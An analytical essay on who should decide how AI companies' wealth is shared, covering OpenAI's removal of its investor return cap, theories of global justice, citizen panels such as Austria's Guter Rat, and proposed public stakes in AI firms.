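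The cap was fair to the investors, who knew about it when they put in their money. Whether it was generous depends on how likely they thought OpenAI was to succeed. If they had a 1% chance of a 100-fold return and would otherwise lose everything, they would only break even on average. At 10%, they would average ten times their investment. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, one advantage of this kind of limit is that it directly addresses the inequality that arises when a few lucky shareholders collect a windfall. But shareholders who reach the limit can't receive any more dividends, so they may stop caring whether the company earns more.

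The cap on investors' returns made the nonprofit's board the recipient of the excess, but it did not give the board authority to decide what humanity needed. The cap could have been a fair limit on investors even if the board had spent the money badly or without listening to anyone.

### The removal of OpenAI's cap

In 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit board and investors decided to replace the cap on investors' returns with ordinary shares, and two attorneys general had the power to object. A commission appointed by OpenAI had collected people's views on the nonprofit's future work, and a coalition of California nonprofits lobbied the state's attorney general. People who might have benefited from the profits above the cap could express their views, at least if they lived in certain places, but they had no vote and no right to a response.

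The change does reasonably well on some parts of Buchanan and Keohane's standard. Replacing a cap with shares violates no one's human rights. OpenAI also publicly explained that it needed capital, and Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution may have to change its methods and even its goals.

It does less well on openness. Neither state published a comparison of the cap with the shares, so outsiders had to make their own. Buchanan and Keohane's account relies on independent groups to collect and interpret such information, so OpenAI's subpoenas to some of its nonprofit critics were a bad sign, even though a company in a lawsuit may have legitimate reasons to ask for documents.

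Integrity is harder to judge. A company invites suspicion if it promises to limit its investors' returns and then removes the limit once large returns look more likely. But the nonprofit may have gained from the trade. An independent body might have made the same one. If it had first published the figures, invited objections and answered them, the public would have had better reason to accept the result.

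Democratic states gave only limited consent to the decision. The elected governments of California and Delaware represent about 40 million residents, but the nonprofit's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Kenya's government, for example, had no part in it.

### May owners change their own promises?

A defender of OpenAI could say that this standard is irrelevant. The company's owners limited their own returns voluntarily, and they were free to remove the limit when every party to the agreement consented. Mises Daily explains that libertarians think the right to property holds against everyone, in every country. On this view, a founder in San Francisco needs no more permission to give money to someone in Nairobi than to someone in Oakland.

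The argument that people may do as they like with their own property is strong for a founder who fully owns the money. It is weaker for OpenAI, because one side of the agreement was a charity. Suppose an uncle leaves a child everything his business earns above a certain amount, and a trustee trades that right for some shares. The trade may be excellent, but the trustee can't defend it with that argument. He has to show that it was good for the child. The nonprofit's directors were in a similar position, but their beneficiaries were the world's eight billion people.

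Even if a donor fully owns his money, ownership entitles him only to give it away, not to set the recipient's policy. If a founder offers Kenya's health ministry $1 billion, he may attach conditions, but the ministry may refuse them.

### When no world government exists

The best argument for distributing AI profits privately, rather than through taxes, is that a private distributor can send money abroad now, for example to people in Nairobi. Many people would say that governments should tax these profits and spend the money democratically, but no government could do this for the whole world, and the legislatures that can tax the leading companies answer to their own voters.

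Governments' record on foreign aid supports this up to a point. According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the main donor countries spent only about 0.33% of their combined national income on aid in 2024. Yet that came to about $212 billion, more than the OpenAI Foundation's entire holding. Governments are less generous abroad than at home, but private donors would have to give far more than they do now to replace government aid.

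O'Keefe and colleagues concede that measures passed by democratic institutions are often more legitimate than private ones. They still see a place for a windfall clause because a company can sign one before any legislature or treaty conference acts. An early promise would also bind the company before it was rich enough to defeat a tax by lobbying. If governments turned out to spend the money better than charities, the distributor could give it to governments.

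A distributor that paid governments would still choose which ones to pay and how to divide the money. In the paper's example, a company owes $488 billion in one year. An equal split among the UN's 193 member states would give each about $2.5 billion, which is roughly $250,000 per person in Tuvalu and less than $2 per person in India. Dividing the money equally among everyone alive today would give each person about $60. A distributor could also give more to the poor, as many people would prefer, but would then have to decide how much more.

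O'Keefe and colleagues don't want the company to decide alone how the money is spent. They write that everyone should have some voice, and suggest electing some of the distributor's decision-makers, giving international organizations influence over spending, or letting individuals challenge it in court. Their reply to "just tax it" therefore defends having companies fund the distribution, but gives little support to letting them choose where the money goes.

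They don't think a global tax on AI windfalls is politically feasible at present, but they tentatively suggest that a well-designed and broadly legitimate one should replace the clause, while a poorly designed national tax should not. An independent international body could decide whether a particular tax qualified. The country could collect its tax either way, but the decision would determine whether the company also had to pay the distributor. This would protect people in other countries, but a panel created by private contracts would be judging the laws of elected legislatures.

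### Does justice stop at the border?

The argument from the missing world government assumes that people in other countries should get a share. The philosopher Thomas Nagel would accept part of this. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), he held that everyone has basic human rights and that people must relieve extreme suffering wherever it occurs. But he thought demands for economic equality arise only within a state. Citizens have to obey laws that the state makes in their name, so they can ask why they should accept the resulting inequalities. The state doesn't ask foreigners to accept its laws in the same way. Nagel concluded that it doesn't owe foreigners the same justification, according to a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018).

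If Nagel is right, the woman in Ohio may have a claim of justice to a fair share of American AI wealth, while the woman in Nairobi has a claim only to protection from severe poverty and abuse. A founder who gave the woman in Nairobi more than that would be generous, and wouldn't be doing the job of a world government that doesn't exist. Nagel's view helps defenders of private choice but weakens the case for sharing AI wealth with the whole world.

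Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel dispute Nagel's view in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* ("No Justice Outside the State?", 2006). They argue that states can't realistically leave the WTO, so its rules bind people in much the way a government's do. Kenya, for example, has to protect foreign companies' copyrights and patents as a condition of membership. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), Cohen and Sabel think this gives people a claim to "inclusion", which is less than equality. Arash Abizadeh points instead to borders, where a Kenyan programmer refused entry to the United States is subject to American force that nobody has to justify to her.

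Harry (2005) reported in *Nagel's Atlas* that A. J. Julius starts from Nagel's own assumptions and concludes that justice is global after all. Participants in the Pomona class raised a simpler problem. If people can demand equality because the state acts in their name, a dictator's subjects, though treated worse, seem to have a weaker claim to it than a democracy's citizens.

These objections make it hard to believe that the woman in Nairobi has no claim of justice, but they don't show how large her claim is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the right response to an unfair trade rule may be to change the rule, which needn't involve sharing wealth equally across the world.

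Nagel thought global justice would probably begin with powerful but illegitimate global institutions, from which people would then demand fairness. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Europe, where governments created a common assembly in 1952 but voters did not elect its successor until 1979. A defender of private distribution could argue that an AI company's fund might also start without a mandate and become more democratic later. But European voters could put pressure on their own governments, while recipients of a private fund might have no way to make its directors give up power.

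### Acting until somebody better can

An emergency can permit someone to act without a vote while also limiting what they may do. Suppose a passer-by finds several injured people after a road accident, and no ambulance has arrived. He may bandage them without a vote, but he should call an ambulance, treat the worst injuries first rather than favour people he likes, and step aside when the paramedics come.

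A private distributor that relies on the absence of a world government can similarly claim to be a temporary trustee, but this argument doesn't give it unlimited discretion. The argument doesn't support grants to Americans, whose government could already tax OpenAI and spend the money. It also doesn't justify ignoring Kenya's elected government, which can't tax OpenAI but can speak for Kenyans about how to spend money in Kenya. The case for paying people directly is stronger where the government is a dictatorship.

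A trustee of this kind shouldn't obstruct its replacement. If a foundation said it had to act because no international tax existed, and then funded a campaign against one, it would be preserving the problem it used to justify its power. Buchanan and Keohane similarly presume that an institution is illegitimate if its practices predictably undermine its own stated goals.

Whether a foundation must also help build a public alternative is more controversial. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the money and nobody else is acting. A foundation could fairly say that creating an international tax is a job for governments. But a foundation that holds money for all of humanity, and decides how to spend it because humanity has no means of deciding, has a reason beyond its wealth to help create those means. This reason applies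 to the OpenAI Foundation, but much less to a founder who fully owns a fortune and wants to give it away.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a modern state with reliable welfare would have seemed unfeasible a few centuries ago, so building a global institution may be less hopeless than it seems. A foundation can also give recipients some power before a world parliament exists.

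### How Gavi and the Global Fund share power

Two health organizations already combine public and private money and give recipients seats on their boards. Gavi buys vaccines for children in poor countries. The Gates Foundation helped launch it with a pledge of $750 million in 1999. The Global Fund, which began work in 2002, pays for programs against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Their boards had these voting members in 2025:

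| | Gavi | Global Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 5 | 8 |
| Recipient governments | 5 | 7 |
| Foundations and companies | 3 | 2 |
| Nonprofits and affected communities | 1 | 3 |
| International agencies | 3 | 0 |
| Research institutes | 1 | 0 |
| Independent individuals | 9 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **20** |

The boards of Gavi and the Global Fund try to reach consensus and vote if they can't. Gavi's board decides by a two-thirds majority, so the five recipient governments can't block a decision by themselves. The Global Fund divides its board into two groups of ten, one for donors and one for recipient governments, nonprofits and affected communities. A decision needs two-thirds of each group, so if everyone is present, any four members of the recipients' group can stop a proposal that all ten donors want.

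The Global Fund also lets countries write their own applications, through committees that include officials, nonprofits and people affected by the diseases. An independent panel of experts reviews the applications. This process meets several parts of Buchanan and Keohane's standard better than a foundation whose directors choose grants among themselves does. The Gates Foundation has one of 27 votes at Gavi, although its money and expertise surely give it more influence than that.

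The woman in Nairobi would still be several steps removed from the decision. Kenya shares a Global Fund seat with other countries in eastern and southern Africa, so she votes for a government that helps choose a representative who has one of 20 votes. Buchanan and Keohane worry that voters' influence can become merely nominal in long chains of delegation like this one.

Recipients with votes on a board also can't make donors pay. In 2025 the Global Fund cut $1.43 billion from grants it had already agreed to, because donors were slow to pay their pledges. That November it raised $11.34 billion towards a target of $18 billion. An AI foundation could avoid this by giving such a fund company shares outright. The recipients would then share control over an endowment that the donor couldn't take back, although its value would depend on the company.

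### Proposals for sharing AI's benefits internationally

Recent proposals mostly concern access to AI and offer people little money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that countries or companies could share: the resources needed to develop AI, access to AI systems, and the financial proceeds. A country could receive a great deal of the first two while its laid-off workers got no income.

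In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. The fund would be less than 2% of what the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025, and about 45 cents for each person in those countries. It could train engineers and pay for shared computers, but it couldn't replace lost wages. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and presented it partly as a way to help poorer countries benefit from AI. The organization's legitimacy would depend a good deal on whether those countries could outvote China.

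Neither proposal would create a world authority with the power to tax AI companies. But a developer could contribute to an international fund without waiting for such an authority, and could make its contribution conditional on recipients having half the votes.

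## Who should choose the recipients and terms, and can panels or trustees stand in for a vote?

Even a fund that gave recipients half the votes would need someone to decide who counted as a recipient. Donors, experts, governments, recipients and randomly chosen citizens could all claim the right to decide, each on a different principle.

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion to give away. The uses in this table are guesses, based on what each group usually knows and cares about.

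| Who chooses | Principle | Likely use of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The donor or the company's board | Ownership | Disease research, worth about a fifth of the yearly budget of the National Institutes of Health |
| Experts on global poverty | Competence | $1,000 each for 8 million of the world's poorest people, if delivery costs a fifth of the money |
| The US government | Representation | $20,000 each for 500,000 laid-off American workers |
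| The recipients | Autonomy | Whatever they need most, once somebody has decided who they are |
| A random sample of citizens | Equality | Grants to many different causes |

The table leaves out equal cash for everyone alive because $10 billion would give each person about $1.20, and sending it would probably cost more than that. Whoever spends the money therefore has to favor some people over others. Even the poverty experts would reach only about one in 100 of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty.

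Competence and equal treatment don't by themselves determine who should choose. Cancer researchers are as competent as poverty experts, but they would probably fund cancer research. A lottery treats people equally only within the population it draws from, so a lottery among Americans gives nobody in Nairobi a chance to serve. A panel of 50 drawn from the whole world would have about nine Indians, nine Chinese and two Americans, and would probably spend little on laid-off workers in Ohio.

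### The terms of the money

If the foundation chooses the laid-off workers, it still has to decide whether each gets $20,000 at once, about $385 a week for a year, or a voucher for training. It may also require proof that AI caused the layoff. If the warehouse in Ohio closed during a recession, just after installing robots, an official could reasonably blame either one. Without a right to appeal, the worker's income for the year would depend on that official's guess.

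Recipients have a better claim to choose the terms than to choose who gets the money. The woman in Ohio probably knows best what help she needs, but she is a poor judge of whether she should get money before the woman in Nairobi, because she would gain from the answer. One solution is for a panel to choose which group gets the money, recipients to choose between a lump sum and weekly payments, and an independent body to hear appeals.

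Timing depends more on the purpose. A research grant can often wait a year, but rent can't.

### Fifty Austrians and €25 million

The clearest example of a donor giving up the choice of recipients is Marlene Engelhorn, who inherited a fortune from her grandmother and objected that Austria, which has no inheritance tax, took none of it. In January 2024 she announced that a representative panel would give away €25 million without her intervention, according to TimesLIVE's *Austrian heiress gives wealth to social, climate and left-wing groups* (2024). The panel was called the Guter Rat für Rückverteilung, or "good council for redistribution".

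Haselmayer (2024), in *Auswahl der Mitglieder des Guten Rats*, describes how the research institute Foresight chose the members of the Guter Rat. The Interior Ministry supplied 10,000 random addresses of residents aged 16 or over, including foreigners who can't vote in Austria's national elections. The organizers wrote to all of them, and 1,424 people (14%) signed up, nearly three times the expected rate.

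The volunteers were not typical Austrians. The share of university graduates among them was more than twice that in the population, and the share of people with only compulsory schooling was less than two-fifths of that in the population. People who thought wealth in Austria was fairly distributed were also underrepresented.

A second lottery corrected most of this. A computer program drew 50 members to match the population on nine characteristics, including income, education, birthplace and opinion on the distribution of wealth. It also kept every volunteer's chance of selection as high as it could. Haselmayer found that the members differed from the population by only 1.5 percentage points on average, although the council had two fewer people with only compulsory schooling than it should have.

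The members met in Salzburg for six weekends between March and June 2024 and received €1,200 for each, compared with €100 at Austria's climate assembly. Haselmayer and Schindler (2024) report in *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung* that 43% of the members they surveyed gave the money as one reason for taking part. One woman said she had mainly been looking forward to free trips to Salzburg and became interested in the subject only after she arrived.

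Engelhorn had moved the €25 million into a trust account before the project started. The members could give it away as they liked, except to political parties, profit-making projects, or groups that were unconstitutional or inhumane.

The fifty citizens chose 77 organizations, which would receive an average of about €325,000 each. In *Austrian heiress lets fifty citizens decide who will get her €25-million fortune*, Paternoster (2024) mentions a homelessness charity and a nature conservation association. The organizations will get the money over several years, according to The News International's *Group of Austrians picks 77 charities for fortune of heiress*.

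Some prominent left-wing groups were on the list, so a critic might suspect that the council shared Engelhorn's politics from the start. The quota for opinions on wealth makes that less likely, though it covered only one political question. The experts invited to brief a council can also change its members' minds, and choosing members by lottery doesn't prevent a one-sided briefing.

It is hard to tell what the members thought of the process. The council commissioned the survey of members from Foresight, the institute that had selected them, and only 39 of the 50 answered the final questionnaire. Haselmayer and Schindler warn that the results would be misleading if the other 11 had been unhappy with the council or held minority views.

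The council could do nothing about Engelhorn's main complaint, that Austria didn't tax her inheritance. Haselmayer and Schindler point out that the council had no connection to the political system. But it had immediate control over the money, whereas governments often ignore the recommendations of official citizens' assemblies.

### OpenAI asks for advice

OpenAI kept the decision over its nonprofit's giving but asked for advice. In April 2025 it appointed a commission to consult people on the question. The members were the labor leader Dolores Huerta, the former media executive Monica Lozano, the health foundation president Robert Ross and the political adviser Jack Oliver. Daniel Zingale, who had advised three California governors, convened the commission. The Decoder reported that it would focus on California and had 90 days to produce a preliminary report.

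The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) held seven listening sessions and heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations. It calculated that the organizations represented over 7 million Americans. That count is generous, since a union official who attends a session has not asked every member what to say. The report still contains plenty that OpenAI might not have wanted to hear. "If we say, we hope they listen, then we've already lost," Brandon Nicholson of the nonprofit Hidden Genius Project told the commissioners.

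The recommendations were not binding. OpenAI's board thanked the commissioners and promised to keep listening, but did not commit to any of their ten recommendations. Its main response was the $50 million People-First AI Fund, which OpenAI announced the same month. The Foundation has since said that it launched the fund on the commission's recommendation.

| What the commission recommended | What the fund has done |
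|---|---|
| Emergency money for community groups, quickly | Made its first grants within five months |
| Long-term funding that doesn't force groups to adopt the funder's language | Gave unrestricted grants, without promising to renew them |
| Regional hubs, including community foundations, that help set priorities | Barred groups that pass money on to others in 2025, and admitted some of them in 2026 |
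| Trying out an AI dividend in a tribal or rural region | Paid only organizations, and barred them from passing grants on to individuals |
| Term limits for grantmaking staff and formal ways to dissent | Included neither in its published terms |

The commission also wanted the nonprofit's directors to put its mission first, but the attorneys general did more about that than OpenAI did.

The terms of OpenAI's People-First AI Fund restricted who could receive money before anyone read an application. Under OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025), applicants had to be American charities working in the United States with budgets under $10 million, and those with budgets below $500,000 had little chance. OpenAI would not discuss individual proposals. Nearly 3,000 organizations applied, and 208 of them, about 7%, shared $40.5 million. Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208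 US nonprofits* reports that the reviewers included outside experts.

The board directed the other $9.5 million itself. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it went to six organizations, an average of about $1.6 million each, or eight times the average in the open call. One was a research center at Boston Children's Hospital, although the open call had barred centers inside larger institutions from applying. The hospital's work on rare diseases may well deserve the money, but applicants who followed the published rules had reason to feel that the board had used different rules.

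The OpenAI Foundation did learn from the first round. In *Committing to communities*, it opened the 2026 round to some community foundations and other groups that make their own grants, because small organizations often can't get money directly from large funders. These groups face stricter terms than other grantees and can't use the money freely. In October the Foundation stressed that its 163 new grantees could choose any company's AI tools, or none. This freedom is valuable because the Foundation controls a company that sells such tools.

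Consultation seems to have influenced a small part of the giving. The fund's $50 million for 2026 is 5% of the $1 billion that Taylor said the Foundation expected to spend over a year. The commission also asked for spending on health and jobs, so some of the rest fits its advice too. But nobody it consulted had the power to choose between curing Alzheimer's and paying an AI dividend.

Zingale defended the nonprofit model by arguing that AI was too important to leave to companies or "even the government sector", according to Newsday. He wanted a "common sector" in which people could take part democratically. The commission showed that people would take part if asked, but OpenAI did not give them a vote.

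### Letting applicants and neighbors decide

In participatory grantmaking, funders let the people they fund make the decisions. FRIDA, a fund for young feminist groups, asks applicants to read one another's proposals and vote on which should get the money, though they can't vote for their own. Applicants know far more about organizing young women in their region than a program officer in New York does, but a well-connected group may collect votes more easily than an unpopular one.

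Giving communities a say over which projects are funded is different from paying for projects that communities lead. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026), a coalition of American foundations, offered $10 million for work in which workers, artists or students set the goals for how AI is used. A community could design such a project without having any say over which projects the coalition funded.

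Big Local, in England, gave residents more control for longer. From 2012, 150 neighborhoods each received just over £1 million from National Lottery funds to spend over ten years or more. A partnership made up mostly of residents decided how to spend the money in each one. Some bought community buildings, and others paid for youth workers or parks.

Researchers led by Jennie Popay, a public health expert at Lancaster University, studied the program for several years. They reported in 2023 that the mental wellbeing of residents who helped run it had improved, mainly among men and people with more education. The evidence that whole neighborhoods benefited was weaker, and some volunteers found the conflicts and workload stressful. So a foundation that hands decisions to a community may help the residents who take part more than their neighbors.

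An experiment in Indonesia suggests that a vote can matter even if it barely changes how the money is spent. The economist Benjamin Olken had 49 villages choose development projects either at a meeting of representatives or by direct vote. He reported in 2010 that the two methods led to fairly similar projects, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied with the result, and more of them said they would contribute to the project. This is evidence that a vote makes people more likely to accept a decision, not that it makes the decision legitimate, but it still weakens the argument that a good panel makes a vote unnecessary.

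### What Meta's board can and can't bind

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board that has reviewed its decisions about what people may post since 2020. The board has no money to distribute, but it is the best-known test of how far a company will bind itself to the decisions of a body it created.

Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for its Oversight Board, and added $150 million in 2022. The trustees can remove a board member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision Meta dislikes. Users can appeal to the board, which chooses a small number of cases to review. Meta must follow the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the board's advice on general policies but doesn't have to follow it.

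A case from Cambodia shows the difference. In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its American fact-checking program. Three months later the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily, without saying whether it had studied their effects on human rights.

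A foundation could set up a similar body with binding power over individual grants but not over the size of the budget or the choice of causes. Even fully independent members might then have no influence over whether the money went to disease research or laid-off workers.

Trustees can carry out clear terms, but if the terms say only that the money must benefit humanity, the trustees have to decide what a legislature normally would.

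### Comparing the substitutes with a vote

A voter can help set the agenda, expect the result to count, vote the decision-makers out later, and complain if she loses. Panels and trustees offer only some of this.

| | Who set the agenda? | Does the result bind? | Can anyone remove or overrule the members? | Can people left out contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guter Rat** | Engelhorn chose the sum, country and exclusions, and members chose the rest | Yes | No, and the council dissolved after six weekends | They had no formal appeal |
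| **OpenAI's commission** | OpenAI | No | OpenAI's board can ignore the advice | They could speak at sessions, but not appeal |
| **Big Local** | The funder chose the areas, and residents chose the projects | Mostly, once the program's managers had approved a plan | Residents could change the partnership's members | Neighbors could join in, but people in other areas could not |
| **Meta's Oversight Board** | Meta limits the types of case, and the board picks among them | On particular posts only | Trustees can remove members for misconduct | Users can appeal, but the board hears few cases |

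The Guter Rat did best at making the result binding, because Engelhorn had already given up the money. An AI founder could easily do the same. None of the four did well for people left out. An Austrian charity that got nothing could not ask anyone to review the decision, and the woman in Nairobi was outside the Guter Rat, the commission and Big Local from the beginning.

### Can fifty people decide for everyone?

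The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks a randomly selected panel of citizens can't authorize a decision on behalf of everyone else. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that giving such panels the power to decide would require other citizens to defer to them blindly.

Lafont argues that panel members resemble the public when they arrive, but after several weekends of briefings and discussion they may hold opinions that most people outside don't share. Changing people's minds is one of the purposes of deliberation. A nurse in Graz who disagrees with the result can't assume that the nurses on the panel decided as she would have done. She didn't choose them and can't vote them out. Lafont still thinks panels could usefully challenge existing policies or draw attention to neglected problems, as long as the public then makes the decision.

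Defenders of sortition, the choice of decision-makers by lottery, reply that people also defer when they elect representatives. In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that elections favor people who are rich, confident or well connected, while a lottery gives everybody the same chance to govern. She would also let citizens propose laws and force a referendum, so they would not have to defer blindly. Her point about equal chances is fair in principle, but each Austrian aged 16 or over had only about one chance in 150,000 of a seat on the Guter Rat.

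The philosopher Alexander Guerrero makes a more practical argument for lotteries. He thinks most voters know too little about what politicians do to hold them to account, which lets powerful interests capture elected officials. People chosen at random need no campaign donations, and nobody can cultivate them for years in advance. That would be an advantage in deciding how to spend AI money, because the companies can afford a lot of lobbying. But a company could easily find the 50 members after the lottery, so the members would need strict rules about gifts and future jobs.

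Ireland has combined panels with votes. In 2017 a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected people recommended legalizing abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. A later assembly recommended changing what the constitution said about women and care. In 2024 voters rejected the government's amendment on care by 74% to 26%. The result shows why a panel's approval can't simply be treated as the public's. It doesn't prove that the public disagreed with the assembly, though, because the government had changed the assembly's wording.

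Lafont is mainly concerned with public decisions, and the Guter Rat made no laws. Whether her objection applies to it depends on whose money it was spending. If Engelhorn fully owned the €25 million, the council took power only from her, not from voters, and she could give it all the authority it needed. A panel is then almost certainly better than one rich person's taste, at least by the standard of equality. But Engelhorn thinks the state should have taxed her inheritance. If part of the money was rightfully the public's, 50 people decided how to spend money that parliament should have controlled, and Lafont's objection is serious.

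The same applies to AI wealth. A founder who owns a fortune outright could hand it to a panel without wronging anyone. The OpenAI Foundation holds its shares for all of humanity, so even a perfectly representative panel of Americans would lack the standing to speak for its beneficiaries. A panel chosen by worldwide lottery would do better. It is also feasible, since the Global Assembly on climate change brought together 100 people from around the world in 2021, mostly online. But no worldwide referendum could approve the panel's decisions, so it would lack Landemore's safeguard.

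A foundation could partly make up for this by putting the money in trust first, letting the panel choose the broad causes as well as the grants, and publishing the panel's reasons. A second panel, drawn in a new lottery, could then hear objections from people who had been left out and send decisions back to the first. These steps would not amount to a vote, but they would give the woman in Nairobi a chance of a seat and a way to complain. The OpenAI Foundation's published grant programs have so far offered her neither.

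## How does a donated public stake differ from a taxed one?

A developer can also give shares to a government and let it choose the recipients and terms. In 2026 OpenAI discussed doing this, and Senator Sanders proposed requiring developers to do it. Both plans would put company shares in a fund that pays Americans a dividend, but Sanders wants a stake ten times as large.

### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI proposed its public wealth fund in April 2026, in a paper that Noema quotes at length. The fund could own a broad range of assets, including companies that build AI and companies that use it, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the first money would come from, and it calls all the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

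The Financial Times reported a more definite version in July. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to put 5% of its shares into one government fund. It was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals would agree, and the plan would probably need an act of Congress.

President Trump liked the idea. He told reporters in June that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). His administration had already taken stakes in other companies through about 30 deals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The best-known deal gave the government 10% of the chipmaker Intel. The government paid with money left over from a Biden-era subsidy program, so Congress didn't have to approve new spending.

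Anthropic has suggested "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI", and Sanders counts the company among the industry's supporters of such a fund. But Anthropic has not committed to giving up any specific percentage. By December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced an agreement.

### Sanders's bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI chips, large AI models or advanced robots. A company with other businesses would first have to split off its AI business within 90 days. That would be hard for a company like Google, which uses AI in nearly everything it sells.

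Companies would pay in new shares instead of cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, so an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. Whenever the company issued more shares later, even to employees, it would have to give the Treasury the same number. OpenAI's 5% would need similar protection. If OpenAI later increased its share count by a quarter and gave the government none of the new shares, the public's 5% would shrink to 4%.

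Altman told Sanders at a June meeting that he also wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but couldn't support a 50% stake, according to Fortune (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

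### Six dollars, a hundred or a thousand

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the public's half of the companies would be worth $7 trillion, which puts their total value at about $14 trillion. The table assumes that each fund pays out 5% of its value a year, as the bill proposes, to 342 million people.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payout | Per person |
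|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $2.1 billion | About $6 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $35 billion | About $100 |
| 50% of all those companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | About $1,000 |

The number of companies affects the payment more than the percentage does. Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the payment by ten, while going from OpenAI alone to all the companies multiplies it by about 16. The $100 figure probably overstates what Altman's plan would pay, because he wanted AI developers to contribute, whereas Sanders would also tax companies that make chips or run data centers. If only Anthropic, valued at $900 billion, joined OpenAI, each person would get about $13.

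The $1,000 may be too high as well. Under the bill, the fund can't be forced to sell shares to make payouts, so most of the cash would have to come from company dividends. Private investors would own the other half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the public to receive $350 billion. That is 5% of their value, while large American companies typically pay little more than 1%, and some AI developers are still losing money. At 1%, each person would get about $205. The fund's managers could sell shares to make up the difference, but the public would then own less each year.

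*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the offer a bad bargain, either based on hype or far too small to cover the damage AI could do. Altman's American Equity Fund would have been more generous, since its yearly 2.5% tax would have given the public about as much in two years as OpenAI now offers once.

### Who can refuse, and who gets the votes?

OpenAI itself chose the 5% and can withdraw the offer. Under Sanders's bill, Congress would set the percentage, and a company that handed over too few shares would owe 60% instead of 50%.

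A voluntary offer is also easier to trade for favors than a tax is. News of the proposed 5% stake came days after the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* pointed out. The White House had asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group of approved partners. Nothing in the reports shows that OpenAI offered shares in exchange for a quicker release. But if faster approvals raised OpenAI's value by a little over 5%, its other shareholders would profit from such a trade even after giving 5% away. The public would then have been paid for a decision that should depend on whether the model is safe.

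That kind of trade would be harder to make over a tax that applied to every company above a threshold, though companies would still lobby over the threshold and what counts as an AI business.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reported that the two sides had set no terms, so the OpenAI shares might not carry voting rights. Even with voting rights, a 5% stake would give the government little formal control, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors through its special stock.

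Sanders would give the public much more control. The Treasury would receive half of every class of stock, which appears to include the Foundation's special stock and the single share that gives Anthropic's founders their control. A seven-person commission would vote the Treasury's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed.

Neither plan gives the woman in Ohio a payment she could sue for. OpenAI hasn't promised her anything, and the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* only authorizes Congress to spend the 5%, so Congress would have to pass another law before she received anything. She could vote against legislators who failed to pass one. The commission would also have to publish its votes every quarter, so she could see what it was doing with her shares.

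### Can a gift become an entitlement?

When a town accepted a library from Carnegie, its residents gained the right to borrow books on the same terms as their neighbors, even though nobody had owed them the building. The same could happen with donated shares. If OpenAI gave up its 5% irrevocably, and Congress passed a law that automatically divided the income equally, the woman in Ohio would have a firmer legal right to her $6 than the bill gives her to $1,000.

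The public still could not increase the gift as it could a tax. If OpenAI gave 5 percent of its shares, nobody could require it to give 6 percent, although Congress could tax the company as well. OpenAI might also attach conditions, such as getting its shares back if Congress raised taxes on AI. If Congress agreed, people's payments would depend partly on whether the company approved of later laws.

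Whether OpenAI should be allowed to choose the percentage depends on whether it owes the public anything. Sanders thinks it does. His bill describes AI as a public resource that gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", and accuses a few oligarchs of essentially stealing other people's creative work. If he is right, the 5% is partial payment of a debt, and OpenAI shouldn't decide how much is enough. If he is wrong, the offer is generous, and a tax would need another justification, such as the needs of people who lose their jobs. Either way, the bill gives no reason for choosing 50% over 20% or 70%.

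### Regulators who own shares

Axios noted that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in its own decisions about limiting the release of the company's models. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raised the same conflict of interest.

The conflict would be much larger under the bill. Suppose a strict safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10%. If the public owned 5% of OpenAI, it would lose about $4 billion, and each person's payment would fall by about 60 cents. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and each payment would fall by about $100, which voters would notice.

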